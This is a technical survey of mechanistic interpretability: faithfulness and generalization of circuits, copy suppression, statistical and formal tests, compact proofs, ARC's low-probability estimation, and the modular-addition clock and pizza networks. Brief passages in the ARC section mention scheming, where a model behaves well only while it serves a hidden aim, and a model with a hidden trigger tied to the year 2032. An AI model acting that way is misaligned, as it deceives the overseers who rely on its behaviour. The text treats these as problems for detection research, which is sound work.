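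In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested replacements for part of a network. They trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets of 20 types, up to ten levels deep, then simplified the vectors that the second layer's attention head uses to decide where to attend. When they kept only four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it.

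Another simplification put all of the head's attention on its highest-scoring position. This worked well on new arrangements, but when the brackets were nested more deeply than in training, the simplified network was slightly more accurate than the original, which got only about 75% right. Describing the head by where it attends most would therefore make the network seem more capable than it is, which is a worse mistake in a safety argument than underestimating the network.

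The same researchers trained larger models on Java code and simplified one head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting in Java code did not lower agreement. The head most sensitive to simplification behaved like an induction head. When the next characters belonged to a word used earlier, simplifying this head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages.

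Newer studies of whole circuits find that some changes of domain matter much more than others. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made variants of four tasks and tested circuits from one variant on another, in models with up to eight billion parameters. Only 43 of 136 pairs transferred in both directions. One task tells the model which object is in which box, then asks what one box contains. A circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 for faithfulness on those questions, where 1 means matching the full model, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Wu and colleagues similarly report that models use different circuits for different sentence templates of the same grammatical task. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections.

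By contrast, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, changed only how common the tokens were in a copying task. They extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits contained different connections but worked about equally well on common and rare tokens, and in every model above 70 million parameters a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance. The same method detected a difference in small networks that the researchers had trained to use two separate mechanisms, so the result is probably not just a failure to detect one. A previous-token summary may likewise hold when the text changes from news articles to novels but fail when it changes to code, and finding this out from behavior requires testing the summary on both novels and code.

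### A head with several apparent jobs

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small shows that a summary can be true on a narrow domain but give a poor idea of what a part does elsewhere. In the sentence about Mary and John, the head lowers the logit of the correct name, so Wang and colleagues called it a negative name mover. Researchers had also called similar heads "anti-induction heads" because they suppress the continuation of repeated patterns.

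*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives a description of the head that covers both behaviors. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier copy and lowers that token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers favor "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. Suppression often improves predictions on ordinary text, but it hurts them in the Mary-and-John task, where the copied name is correct.

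To measure how much of the head's behavior this summary covers, the researchers removed the rest. They kept only the part of the head's output that lowers the logit of the attended token, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. On ordinary web text, this preserved 76.9% of the head's average direct effect on the model's output. Restricting only which tokens the head could act on preserved 95.2%, while restricting only what it wrote preserved 81.1%. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from what the head writes. In the 1% of cases where the head mattered most, the summary preserved 88.1% of the effect.

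The remaining 23% may reflect other things the head does, or an imprecise description of its copy suppression. The test also used the head's own attention weights to determine how strongly it acted. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain exactly when or how much the head suppresses copying. A rule that replaced the head would have to specify this too, so the 76.9% figure does not measure how well a complete replacement would work.

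### Inputs chosen to cause a failure

A low failure rate offers little protection against someone looking for failures. Suppose a summary fails on one input in ten million. In ordinary use this hardly matters, but someone who automatically tries ten million random prompts has a 63% chance of finding a failure. Someone who can use the network's weights to guide the search may need far fewer attempts. Palumbo and colleagues found formulas that break the apparent rules of the neurons they studied, so such inputs can exist even when a rule holds on average.

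The search by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, which they call adversarial, is a weaker test than an attack because it ranks inputs they had already sampled and does not construct new ones. A determined attacker could find an input at least as bad as the worst one in the sample, and probably worse. The researchers expect larger failures on objects outside their list, and ask "what happens when Mary has secret plans to give an atomic bomb?"

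### Different circuits that pass the same tests

More than one circuit may pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by checking every possible circuit in very small networks. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are only four possible input pairs, but the researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly when they deleted everything else. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 consistent ways to describe its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total.

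The median number of explanations of this kind grew from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers rose from two to five neurons. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity, but didn't bring it down to one.

Testing on more inputs does not necessarily settle which circuit is right. In an even smaller XOR network, with two neurons in each hidden layer, several subcircuits give the right answer on all four inputs. Neither adding noise to the inputs nor stretching them, for example from (0, 1) to (0, 10), clearly separates the best two. If the network trains without noise, one subcircuit can do better on noisy inputs and another on stretched ones.

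Tests that change activations inside the original network slightly favor one of the two subcircuits. But extreme changes to neurons outside the subcircuits alter the network's output in ways that neither subcircuit predicts, so even the better candidate doesn't fully account for what can affect the network.

Méloux and colleagues discuss one response, that an explanation need not be unique if it lets us predict and control the network. This seems right for prediction on a fixed domain. Two circuits that agree on every input in the domain predict equally well, and two mechanisms for the same attention pattern may be interchangeable there for the same reason. We can test every exact input to XOR, but tests of language models cover only a tiny part of their domain, so two explanations that agree on every tested prompt may make different predictions about the next one.

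In larger language models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found different circuits even when they repeated the search with tokens of the same frequency, yet the circuits worked interchangeably. This also suggests a less discouraging interpretation, in which the search may be choosing different subsets of connections from one redundant mechanism. If so, the exact list of connections is uncertain, but a description of what they do together may be fairly stable.

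### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common expectations about circuits into statistical tests. Shi and colleagues define them roughly as follows:

- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit is about as likely to do better than the full model as to do worse.
- **Independence:** after ablating the circuit, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the full model's performance.
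- **Minimality:** every connection in the circuit matters more than connections added at random.

They applied the tests to two synthetic circuits, which programmers had built into a transformer, and four that researchers had discovered in trained ones.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
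| Python documentation, small model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The discovered circuits were still much better than random ones. But the circuit for years could lose about half its connections without becoming less faithful, and the Mary-and-John circuit could lose about a fifth.

In the equivalence and independence tests, a pass is weaker evidence than a fail. A circuit passes if the data show no significant departure from the ideal, which is easier with a small sample. The researchers did not measure how often these tests would miss a real departure. As with 10,000 trials and no failures, a real failure could go undetected, but here nobody has calculated how large it could be.

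Shi and colleagues took each circuit as given. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, later tested whether the search would find the same circuit again by repeatedly resampling the data and rerunning the search. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of the connections that appeared in either. The researchers tentatively propose 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also note that instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally correct, because some of it could come from small samples or from approximations in the search.

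*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes another comparison, which is to run the same analysis on a network of the same design with random weights. If the analysis produces an equally convincing explanation there, its explanation of the trained network is not good evidence about what that network learned. The paper calls this a low bar, since an explanation can pass the test and still be wrong.

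The score that all these comparisons use also has a problem. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits produced by four search methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, a standard faithfulness score was higher for the circuit that gave the model's answer less often on new prompts. The researchers attribute this partly to ablation, which gives the circuit's parts inputs they would not receive in the intact network. When they restored some of the original signals, the ranking reversed in 96 of 100 selected cases. However, they also used ablation to measure which circuit gave the model's answers more often, so the result partly shows that two reasonable scores can disagree.

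### What narrows each gap

Better tests reduce these problems. Wider sampling narrows the rare-input gap, but slowly, since ten times as many trials without a failure lower the upper limit on the failure rate by a factor of ten. It narrows the changed-domain gap only for the domains it includes. Researchers should also report results separately for each kind of input, because one description can score well on varied data while covering two mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of arithmetic and the box task, the circuit they found scored 0.92 on the first and 0.70 on the second, about as well as or better than circuits found on each task alone. But most of its connections came from one or both of those separate circuits, which barely worked on each other's tasks.

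Interventions help separate explanations that make the same predictions on ordinary inputs. They can also put a part into states that the sample never produced, which gives some evidence about how the part would behave if the domain changed. But real inputs may never produce those states either, so a summary that fails only under intervention may never fail in use. Geng and colleagues' results suggest that a good score under ablation can partly reflect how well a circuit performs on unnatural inputs.

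Searching for counterexamples is the most direct way to narrow the adversary gap, and it also finds rare failures that random sampling would miss. One counterexample refutes a claim about every input. A search that finds none shows only that this search failed, so its value depends on how strong it was compared with what an attacker might try. Closing the gap completely would take an argument that covers untested inputs. For example, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a circuit stays close to the full network throughout a neighborhood of the tested inputs.

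## Proving bounds on a model with unopened parts

A proof about a network covers inputs that nobody has tried, and it doesn't always require opening every part. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed this for small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They wanted to prove statements such as "this network answers correctly on at least 95% of inputs" with far less computation than running the network on every input.

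Each of their proofs combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program takes the network's weights and outputs a number b. The argument, which people write only once, shows that for any weights at all,

b ≤ the network's true accuracy

Running the program on a particular network then proves that the network's accuracy is at least b. The explanation of the network only affects which program the researchers write. Because the argument holds for any weights, a wrong explanation can't make the bound false, but can make it too low to be useful.

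Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. A program that always outputs 0 is very short, but its bound is vacuous, meaning that it holds for any model. A program that runs the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but is the longest. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof than this, with a bound still close to the true accuracy.

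A proof can't rely on ordinary ablation, because a part's real output might do more harm than the replacement. Gross and colleagues instead use pessimal ablation, which sets whatever the explanation leaves out to whichever of its possible values would hurt accuracy most. If the network still answers correctly with that value, it will answer correctly whatever the part really outputs.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

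The researchers trained a transformer with one attention head and no MLP layer to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

The model splits into three paths: the head's QK path, which determines where the last position attends; its OV path, which determines what the head copies; and a direct path, which bypasses the head and carries the last token to the output. The researchers found the same algorithm in all the copies. The last position attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, almost regardless of what the last number is, and the head copies what it attends to. The direct path and the order of the numbers have little effect. The copying is slightly unreliable for roughly the seven smallest numbers,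 but only about one input in 7,000 consists entirely of those.

The table gives the average results for four proofs.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Split it into three paths and enumerate each | 0.953 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Use the full interpretation | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| The same, without one averaging trick | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

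The first proof treats the model as a black box and takes about 140 trillion operations. This approach soon becomes impossible for longer inputs. For a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers, it would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020.

The second proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For example, the input might be 10, 50, 20, 30. If we ignore the small effect of order, the logit of any wrong answer minus the logit of the right answer lies between the values of that difference for two simpler inputs, 10, 50, 10, 30 and 20, 50, 20, 30. If the model is right on both of these, it must also be right on the original. The researchers therefore only need to check inputs with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other. To cover the effect of order, they assume the worst possible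 order.

This takes about four million times less computation than running every input, but lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The guarantee drops because one failure on a simpler input disqualifies all the inputs that depend on it, even those the model gets right. The same proof works on longer inputs, guaranteeing average accuracies of 94.1% for five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty, in under two minutes.

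The third proof avoids checking every combination of three numbers. Because attention grows steadily with the size of a number, the researchers group together all numbers sufficiently far below the largest and assume that the head copies whichever of them would do the most harm. They also work out the worst contribution of the direct path separately from that of the head. This reduces the computation by another factor of 16, but the guarantee falls to about 0.70, partly because the separate worst cases may never occur together.

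The averaging trick reduces this last problem. Suppose one part of a network contributes y and another contributes −y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but adding the lowest value of each part gives −10. We can avoid this by moving the variation that the parts share into one term before taking the worst case. In the trained models, the direct path's contribution varies little with the last number. The researchers therefore add its average to the head's contribution exactly and take the worst case only over the small remainder. Without this step, the guarantee is only 0.35.

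A guarantee of 0.70 means that the model is provably right on 70% of inputs. The program counts only those inputs, so the guarantee is a worst-case claim about them, which is stronger than an average. On the other 30%, the proof failed to exclude an error, although the model actually makes hardly any. The 0.70 is therefore neither the model's accuracy nor a measure of how correct the explanation is.

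Testing a model on ten thousand random inputs would usually give its average accuracy to within a tenth of a percentage point, which is a better estimate than a proof gives and takes less work. A proof adds certainty and a way to grade explanations. Some of the proofs approximate attention by a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. Gross and colleagues found that these proofs gave tighter bounds for models that fit the pattern more closely, even when the proofs were equally long. But across all their proofs, those that used more of the interpretation tended to be shorter and give looser bounds, because shorter proofs discard more information. A fair comparison of explanations therefore has to consider both the length of the proofs and the tightness of their bounds.

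In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) favor this kind of grading because other tests can leave researchers with no good reason to choose between explanations. They cite two teams whose incompatible explanations of the same model both looked valid. Compact proofs don't require anyone to judge which explanation sounds better, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

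### Unexplained dimensions

The last column of the table measures how much each proof leaves unopened. It counts unexplained dimensions, which are the separate numbers one would still have to look up to predict the model fully if the explanation's claims about its structure are right. The black-box proof leaves 64 logits for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. After the split into three paths, most of what remains is three 64-by-64 tables. They show how strongly each input number attends to each other number, how copying each number affects each logit, and how the last number affects each logit. Together they contain about 12,000 entries, which rounds to 2¹⁴.

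Each of these tables describes a path as an unopened part, but unlike most behavioral summaries, it covers every possible input. The OV path is the clearest example. Gross and colleagues multiplied its matrices together and used all 4,096 entries of the result, without working out how the weights copy 64 different numbers when the model represents each as a vector of only 32 coordinates.

Leaving a part unopened therefore doesn't make a proof less certain if researchers can check the part exhaustively, but it does require more computation. Gross and colleagues found ways to avoid multiplying out the matrices of the QK and direct paths, but not those of the OV path. They attribute this failure partly to not understanding how the OV path copies.

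Exhaustive checking is possible here because each path reads one or two tokens from a short list. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a similar table of token pairs for a first-layer head would have 2.5 billion entries. Building that table is feasible, but it would leave out the effect of position. Heads in later layers read vectors that depend on all the preceding text, so they have far too many possible inputs to list. To prove anything about such a head, researchers have to either open it or bound its behavior without listing every case.

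### Small errors and useless bounds

Such limits can be far too loose even when the errors are tiny. In the model that finds the largest number, the attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. In their product, the pattern "larger numbers get more attention" is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern. To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues separated the strongest patterns from each matrix and looked for a limit on the effect of the leftovers. In one model, the leftovers change the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85, while the scores of neighboring numbers typically differ by about 7 on the same scale. The leftovers therefore hardly matter, but this is difficult to prove without multiplying the matrices.

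| How the limit is calculated | Largest possible effect of the leftovers |
|---|---|
| Multiply the four matrices and read off the answer | 1.85 |
| Multiply them, then use the most that the product can stretch a vector | 10.7 |
| Use the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 |
| Use the overall size of each matrix (the root of its summed squared entries) | 2,732 |

The attention scores for the numbers 0 and 63 differ by only about 440, so with a limit of 2,732, the leftovers could reverse the head's ranking of any two numbers. A more careful calculation, which also avoids multiplying the matrices, lowers the limit to 97. When the researchers combined it with a similar shortcut for the direct path, they could guarantee an accuracy of only 0.29 for this model.

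The limits grow because a worst-case calculation must allow for every error reinforcing the others. The four leftover matrices can stretch a vector by factors of up to about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. If each matrix stretched most in the direction that the previous one produced, the combined factor would be about 30, but their product stretches vectors by at most 7.6. The leftovers look like random noise, so perfect alignment would be very unlikely, but they have no known structure that a short proof could use to rule it out.

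Gross and colleagues call this "compounding structureless noise." For example, one hundred independent errors of +1 or −1 typically add up to about 10 in either direction, but the total is only guaranteed to stay within 100. In a deep network, the gap between the typical error and the guaranteed limit can widen at every layer, as in the earlier example where ten summaries with errors of 0.01 allowed a total error of 10.23. The researchers suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors stay small.

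The same problem affects an attempt to generate compact proofs automatically. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) starts from a crosscoder, which learns one set of features to reconstruct a network's activity at many layers. Reconstruction errors compound from layer to layer in the proof, so the bounds are informative within a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model, even though the main model studied has only 33 million parameters and writes simple stories.

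Part of the error in the MLP layers arises because the proof attributes each neuron's activity to its single strongest feature. In an ordinary crosscoder, that feature supplies on average only 30% of the total input from features. Penalizing the other features during training raised this share to 60% and barely worsened reconstruction. The choice of how to divide a network into parts can therefore reduce the errors, but in this case the bound for the whole model was still not useful.

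### Estimates that presume independence

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with a typical case. This idea comes from *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, a 2022 paper by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu. The method treats two quantities as independent until someone finds a reason why they are related, and then revises the estimate. For the hundred errors above, it would give a typical total of about 10. This is a heuristic estimate, not a proof, and it can be wrong.

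The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit where Christiano and others have developed the idea, wants to use it on failures too rare to find by sampling. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the potential gain with a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Multiplying the probabilities gives 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million. But the answer depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

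ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Running N random inputs through a network estimates its average output with an expected squared error of

σ² / N

where σ² is the variance of the output. The principle holds that every network has a fairly short explanation that lets an algorithm do at least as well in the same time, by reasoning from the network's structure. ARC hopes that an algorithm that matches sampling on every network would do much better on trained ones, because they have more structure to exploit. Since an explanation could cheat by simply stating the average, the principle requires good estimates across a whole family of related questions.

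These explanations would be very different from circuit explanations. ARC expects them to be written in a formal language and thinks they may be as large and as incomprehensible to people as the network itself. An algorithm would read them, so the network's parts would be open to the algorithm even if no person understood them.

ARC has no formal definition of reasoning from structure, although it gives examples. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the output is 1 on all hundred inputs that the algorithm tries. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. ARC's algorithm should treat the hundred inputs as exceptions and keep its estimate close to 0 until it has an explanation of why the output is 1. It must also be possible to find that explanation, and ARC hopes that this will take at most about as long as training the network.

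*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a more specific objection about finding explanations. Scheming, in which a model behaves well only while it suits a hidden aim, may not affect the model's performance in training. A search for explanations must still reliably account for scheming, without using up its capacity on countless other details that don't affect performance. It is unclear what would make the search pick out scheming. In 2026 someone who had returned to ARC replied that ARC now had much clearer answers to most such questions. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* would prefer a less ambitious project that tests and improves particular assumptions over one that aims at a universal theory of interpretability.

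Progress so far is mostly on random problems. In 2025 ARC found algorithms that compete with sampling for several of these, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extended this to neural networks with random weights. The method starts from a description of how the inputs vary and calculates how each layer changes that description, without running any input through the network. The simplest versions track averages and how pairs of neurons vary together, while more accurate ones also measure departures from a bell curve.

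Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, their best algorithm needs less computation than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used the more common ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithms beat sampling across computing budgets spanning a factor of ten million, in some cases by more than a hundredfold. Their advantage grew as the event in question became rarer.

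These results show that presuming independence can work through several layers, where a worst-case bound would tend to grow very large. But random weights are a favorable case for this assumption. Training creates relationships between neurons, and an estimate that presumes independence could miss one that acts as a hidden trigger. The Alignment Research Center reports some progress on trained two-layer networks and has since launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

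### Circuits certified over a region

Researchers can also keep the worst-case guarantee but restrict it to a smaller set of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan do this for circuits in image classifiers. They take a few test images and consider every image that differs from one of them by at most a small amount ε in any pixel. This region contains infinitely many inputs, so sampling cannot cover it.

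The researchers define two kinds of robustness, both with a tolerance δ for the difference between the circuit's output and the full network's.

- A circuit is input-robust if the difference stays within δ for every image in the region, when everything outside the circuit has a fixed value such as zero.
- A circuit is patching-robust if the difference stays within δ on the test images themselves, when the parts outside the circuit take any values that some image in the region would give them.

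Patching-robustness is like pessimal ablation, but limited to the activations that the parts outside the circuit produce on images in the region. The guarantee covers all of those activations, so nobody needs to know what the parts compute.

To certify either property, the researchers join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. For input-robustness, both receive the same image, and the combined network outputs both answers. For patching-robustness, the circuit receives a test image and the full network receives any image from the region, which supplies the values for the parts outside the circuit. A verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output over a whole region, then checks whether the two answers can differ by more than δ. To find a circuit, the researchers start with the whole network and remove one component at a time, as long as the verifier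 can still certify the result.

The researchers compared these circuits with ones found by the same search when it used a test on sampled images instead of the verifier. The circuits' components were single neurons or, in most of the networks, filters, each of which detects one pattern anywhere in the image. The table shows the results for input-robustness.

| Images | Components in the network | Size of sampled circuits | Sampled circuits that were robust | Size of certified circuits |
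|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 |
| Airport runways | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 |

All the certified circuits are robust by construction. The percentages leave out the 1 to 5% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time on the sampled circuit, too few to change the conclusion that most sampled circuits matched the network on the test images but failed on some almost identical image. Adding one to three components usually fixed this. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with ordinary ablation passed the test for patching-robustness. Finding a certified input-robust circuit took about three minutes on average for the runway network and 50 minutes for the photographs, while sampling took less than a second.

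The certificate also becomes less informative as the region grows. For handwritten digits, increasing ε from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the average size of a certified circuit from 15.8 to 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons. Because a circuit that large contains nearly the whole network, it is easy to guarantee but explains very little.

The guarantees for certified circuits hold without exception, but only in small regions around a few images, whereas the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues cover a task's entire domain and allow errors on some of it. Like an ordinary faithfulness test, a certificate doesn't check any description of what the circuit's components do. To certify a behavioral summary in the same way, researchers would have to write it as a rule and replace the component with that rule in the combined network.

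Scale is the main obstacle. Exact verification of networks like these is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The handwritten-digit network has 10,479 parameters, compared with 124 million in GPT-2 small, and none of the four networks processes language.

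## Opening the last unopened layer of a modular-addition network

Researchers have made one fairly direct comparison between a summary of a layer's behavior and the mechanism later found inside it. The summary dates from 2023 and describes what one layer does in small networks that add numbers. In late 2024, a team worked out how the layer's weights produce that behavior and measured how well their account fits.

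In modular addition, the network receives two whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1 and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. Hours on a clock work this way with p = 12, so 8 + 6 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and an MLP layer of 512 neurons on this task, using p = 113. The network first memorized the 30% of pairs in its training data and only much later began to answer the other pairs correctly, a delay known as grokking.

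### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents each number as an angle. At frequency f, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πf/p, and the embedding contains cos(wa) and sin(wa). According to their account, the network then adds the two angles and gives each possible answer c the logit

clock logit = cos(w(a + b − c))

This is largest when c is the correct sum. With a single frequency, some wrong answers get almost the same logit, so the network adds the results for five frequencies, whose peaks coincide only at the correct answer. This method became known as the clock algorithm.

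Adding angles in this way requires multiplication, since cos(w(a + b)) equals cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). Attention can multiply, because its weights depend on the input and scale what a head copies. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, removed this option by fixing the attention weights to be equal in a network with p = 59. Attention could then only add the two vectors, which amounts to finding the midpoint between two points on a circle:

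midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

The midpoint lies at half the combined angle, so the MLP layer has to double the angle. Zhong and colleagues called this the pizza algorithm because the midpoints for each answer fall into two opposite slices of the circle. It produces

pizza logit = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the center. If a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is close to the center, where all the slices meet, and the logits barely differ between answers. At frequency 12, for example, the factor is 0.03 when a and b differ by 27. Other frequencies can make up for this, since the factor for the same pair is 0.73 at frequency 18 and 0.98 at frequency 22.

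### What researchers knew about the MLP layer

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm, but they mostly described the MLP layer by its output. They identified ten directions in the layer's activity that matter to the logits, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, the predicted wave, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), explained 93 to 98% of the variance. They also fitted simple formulas to most individual neurons. These results don't explain how the neurons turn their inputs into those waves.

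The summary was nevertheless very accurate. A weighted sum of five clock terms explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits, and replacing the logits with this sum lowered the loss on test data. As with the 2-SAT network, though, a replacement can do well because it is good at the task, even if it doesn't match what the network computes.

Zhong and colleagues pointed out that |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, so a few absolute values can approximately double an angle. In a related network without attention, they listed the weights of the 44 neurons that mainly serve one frequency and plotted the neurons' combined output, which closely followed a wave at the doubled angle. This confirmed that the weights double the angle but did not explain why these 44 sets of weights do so.

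Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) object in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* that such checks still treat the layer as a black box, because they try every input. With p = 59 there are only 3,481 pairs, so trying them all leaves no uncertainty about untested inputs. But the summary did not explain the doubling, and it offered no way to check the layer that would remain practical with far more inputs.

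### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Yip and colleagues studied a pizza-type network with p = 59 and 512 neurons. The network uses the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. Nearly every neuron works mainly at one frequency, in both its input and output. Each neuron has an input phase φ, a fixed angle that shifts the wave it responds to. Its output phase is almost exactly 2φ, and the phases of the neurons at each frequency are spread around the whole circle.

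Leaving out the factor that depends on a − b, a neuron with phase φ has the activation

ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)]

The neuron adds this activation, multiplied by cos(wc + 2φ), to the logit of each answer c, so it gives the biggest boost to answers whose angle wc is −2φ. It is most active when the half-angle w(a + b)/2 equals −φ, which means that w(a + b) is also −2φ. Each neuron therefore doubles the half-angle for the sums it responds to most strongly.

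One neuron does this crudely, since it also responds to other sums and boosts other answers. These errors largely cancel when we add up all the neurons at one frequency. With many neurons around the circle, the total approximates an integral:

∫ from −π to π of ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w(a + b − c))

We can plot the expression inside the integral as a curve against φ. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. The rectangle's height is the value of the curve at the neuron's phase, and its width depends on the size of the neuron's weights. The total area is two thirds of the clock logit, and restoring the factor we left out gives the pizza logit.

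The identity is easy to check when a + b = 0 and c = 0. ReLU[cos φ] is positive only between −π/2 and π/2, so the left side becomes

∫ from −π/2 to π/2 of cos φ · cos 2φ dφ = 2 · (1 − 2/3) = 2/3

The right side is also 2/3, because cos 0 = 1. For a wrong answer half a circle away, wc = π, and both sides are −2/3. Even a few neurons come close, since sixteen evenly spaced rectangles of equal width give 0.693 for the correct answer, 4% too high.

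### Actual error and provable error

Yip and colleagues calculated how far the network's rectangle sum is from the true integral on all inputs. They also proved a limit on this error without running the network on any input.

| Frequency | Actual relative error | Provable limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

These errors are fractions of the integral's average size. Predicting that the layer outputs nothing would give an error of 1, so any limit below 1 is informative. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so the curve can differ from the top of a rectangle by at most twice the horizontal distance from the neuron's phase. To prove the limit, Yip and colleagues add up these differences, plus an allowance for output phases that are not exactly double the input phases. The calculation takes time proportional to the number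 of neurons, and the result holds for every a, b and c. Gross and colleagues treat short proofs with useful bounds as a sign of understanding, and by that standard the integral explains something real about the layer.

But the limits are roughly 11 to 16 times the actual errors. The proof assumes that the curve is always at its steepest and that every rectangle is wrong in the same direction. In practice, rectangles that are too tall offset others that are too short. In the example with sixteen neurons, the same argument allows an error of 1.23, nearly twice the integral, although the true error is 0.03.

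The phases of the trained network's neurons are also far from evenly spaced. At frequency 12, the differences between neighboring phases average 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. Rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and Yip and colleagues could not find an efficient way to account for how these errors cancel. Their analysis explains why the layer's output resembles a doubled angle, but not why it is so accurate.

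The limit also leaves out the neurons' biases, their weaker frequencies and the path around the MLP layer, so it does not guarantee that the network answers correctly. We know the network is always right because the researchers tried every pair of inputs.

To see whether the account generalizes, the researchers trained another 150 networks from different random starting points. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, and another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions. The account also requires phase doubling and even spacing. Of those 100 networks, 78 had output phases close to double the input phases at every frequency, and 54 passed a lenient test for even spacing. Across all the frequencies that the 100 networks use, the actual error in approximating the integral was below 0.1 in 82% of cases, so uneven spacing apparently does not always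 spoil the approximation.

### The correction missing from the pizza formula

Yip and colleagues found that the clock formula fits the network's logits better than the pizza formula, although the pizza formula should fit better if the layer works as the integral suggests. The table gives R², the share of the variance in the logits that each formula explains.

| Logits | Pizza formula | Clock formula |
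|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues' network, using one frequency's circle | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Yip and colleagues' network, complete | 0.86 | 0.98 |
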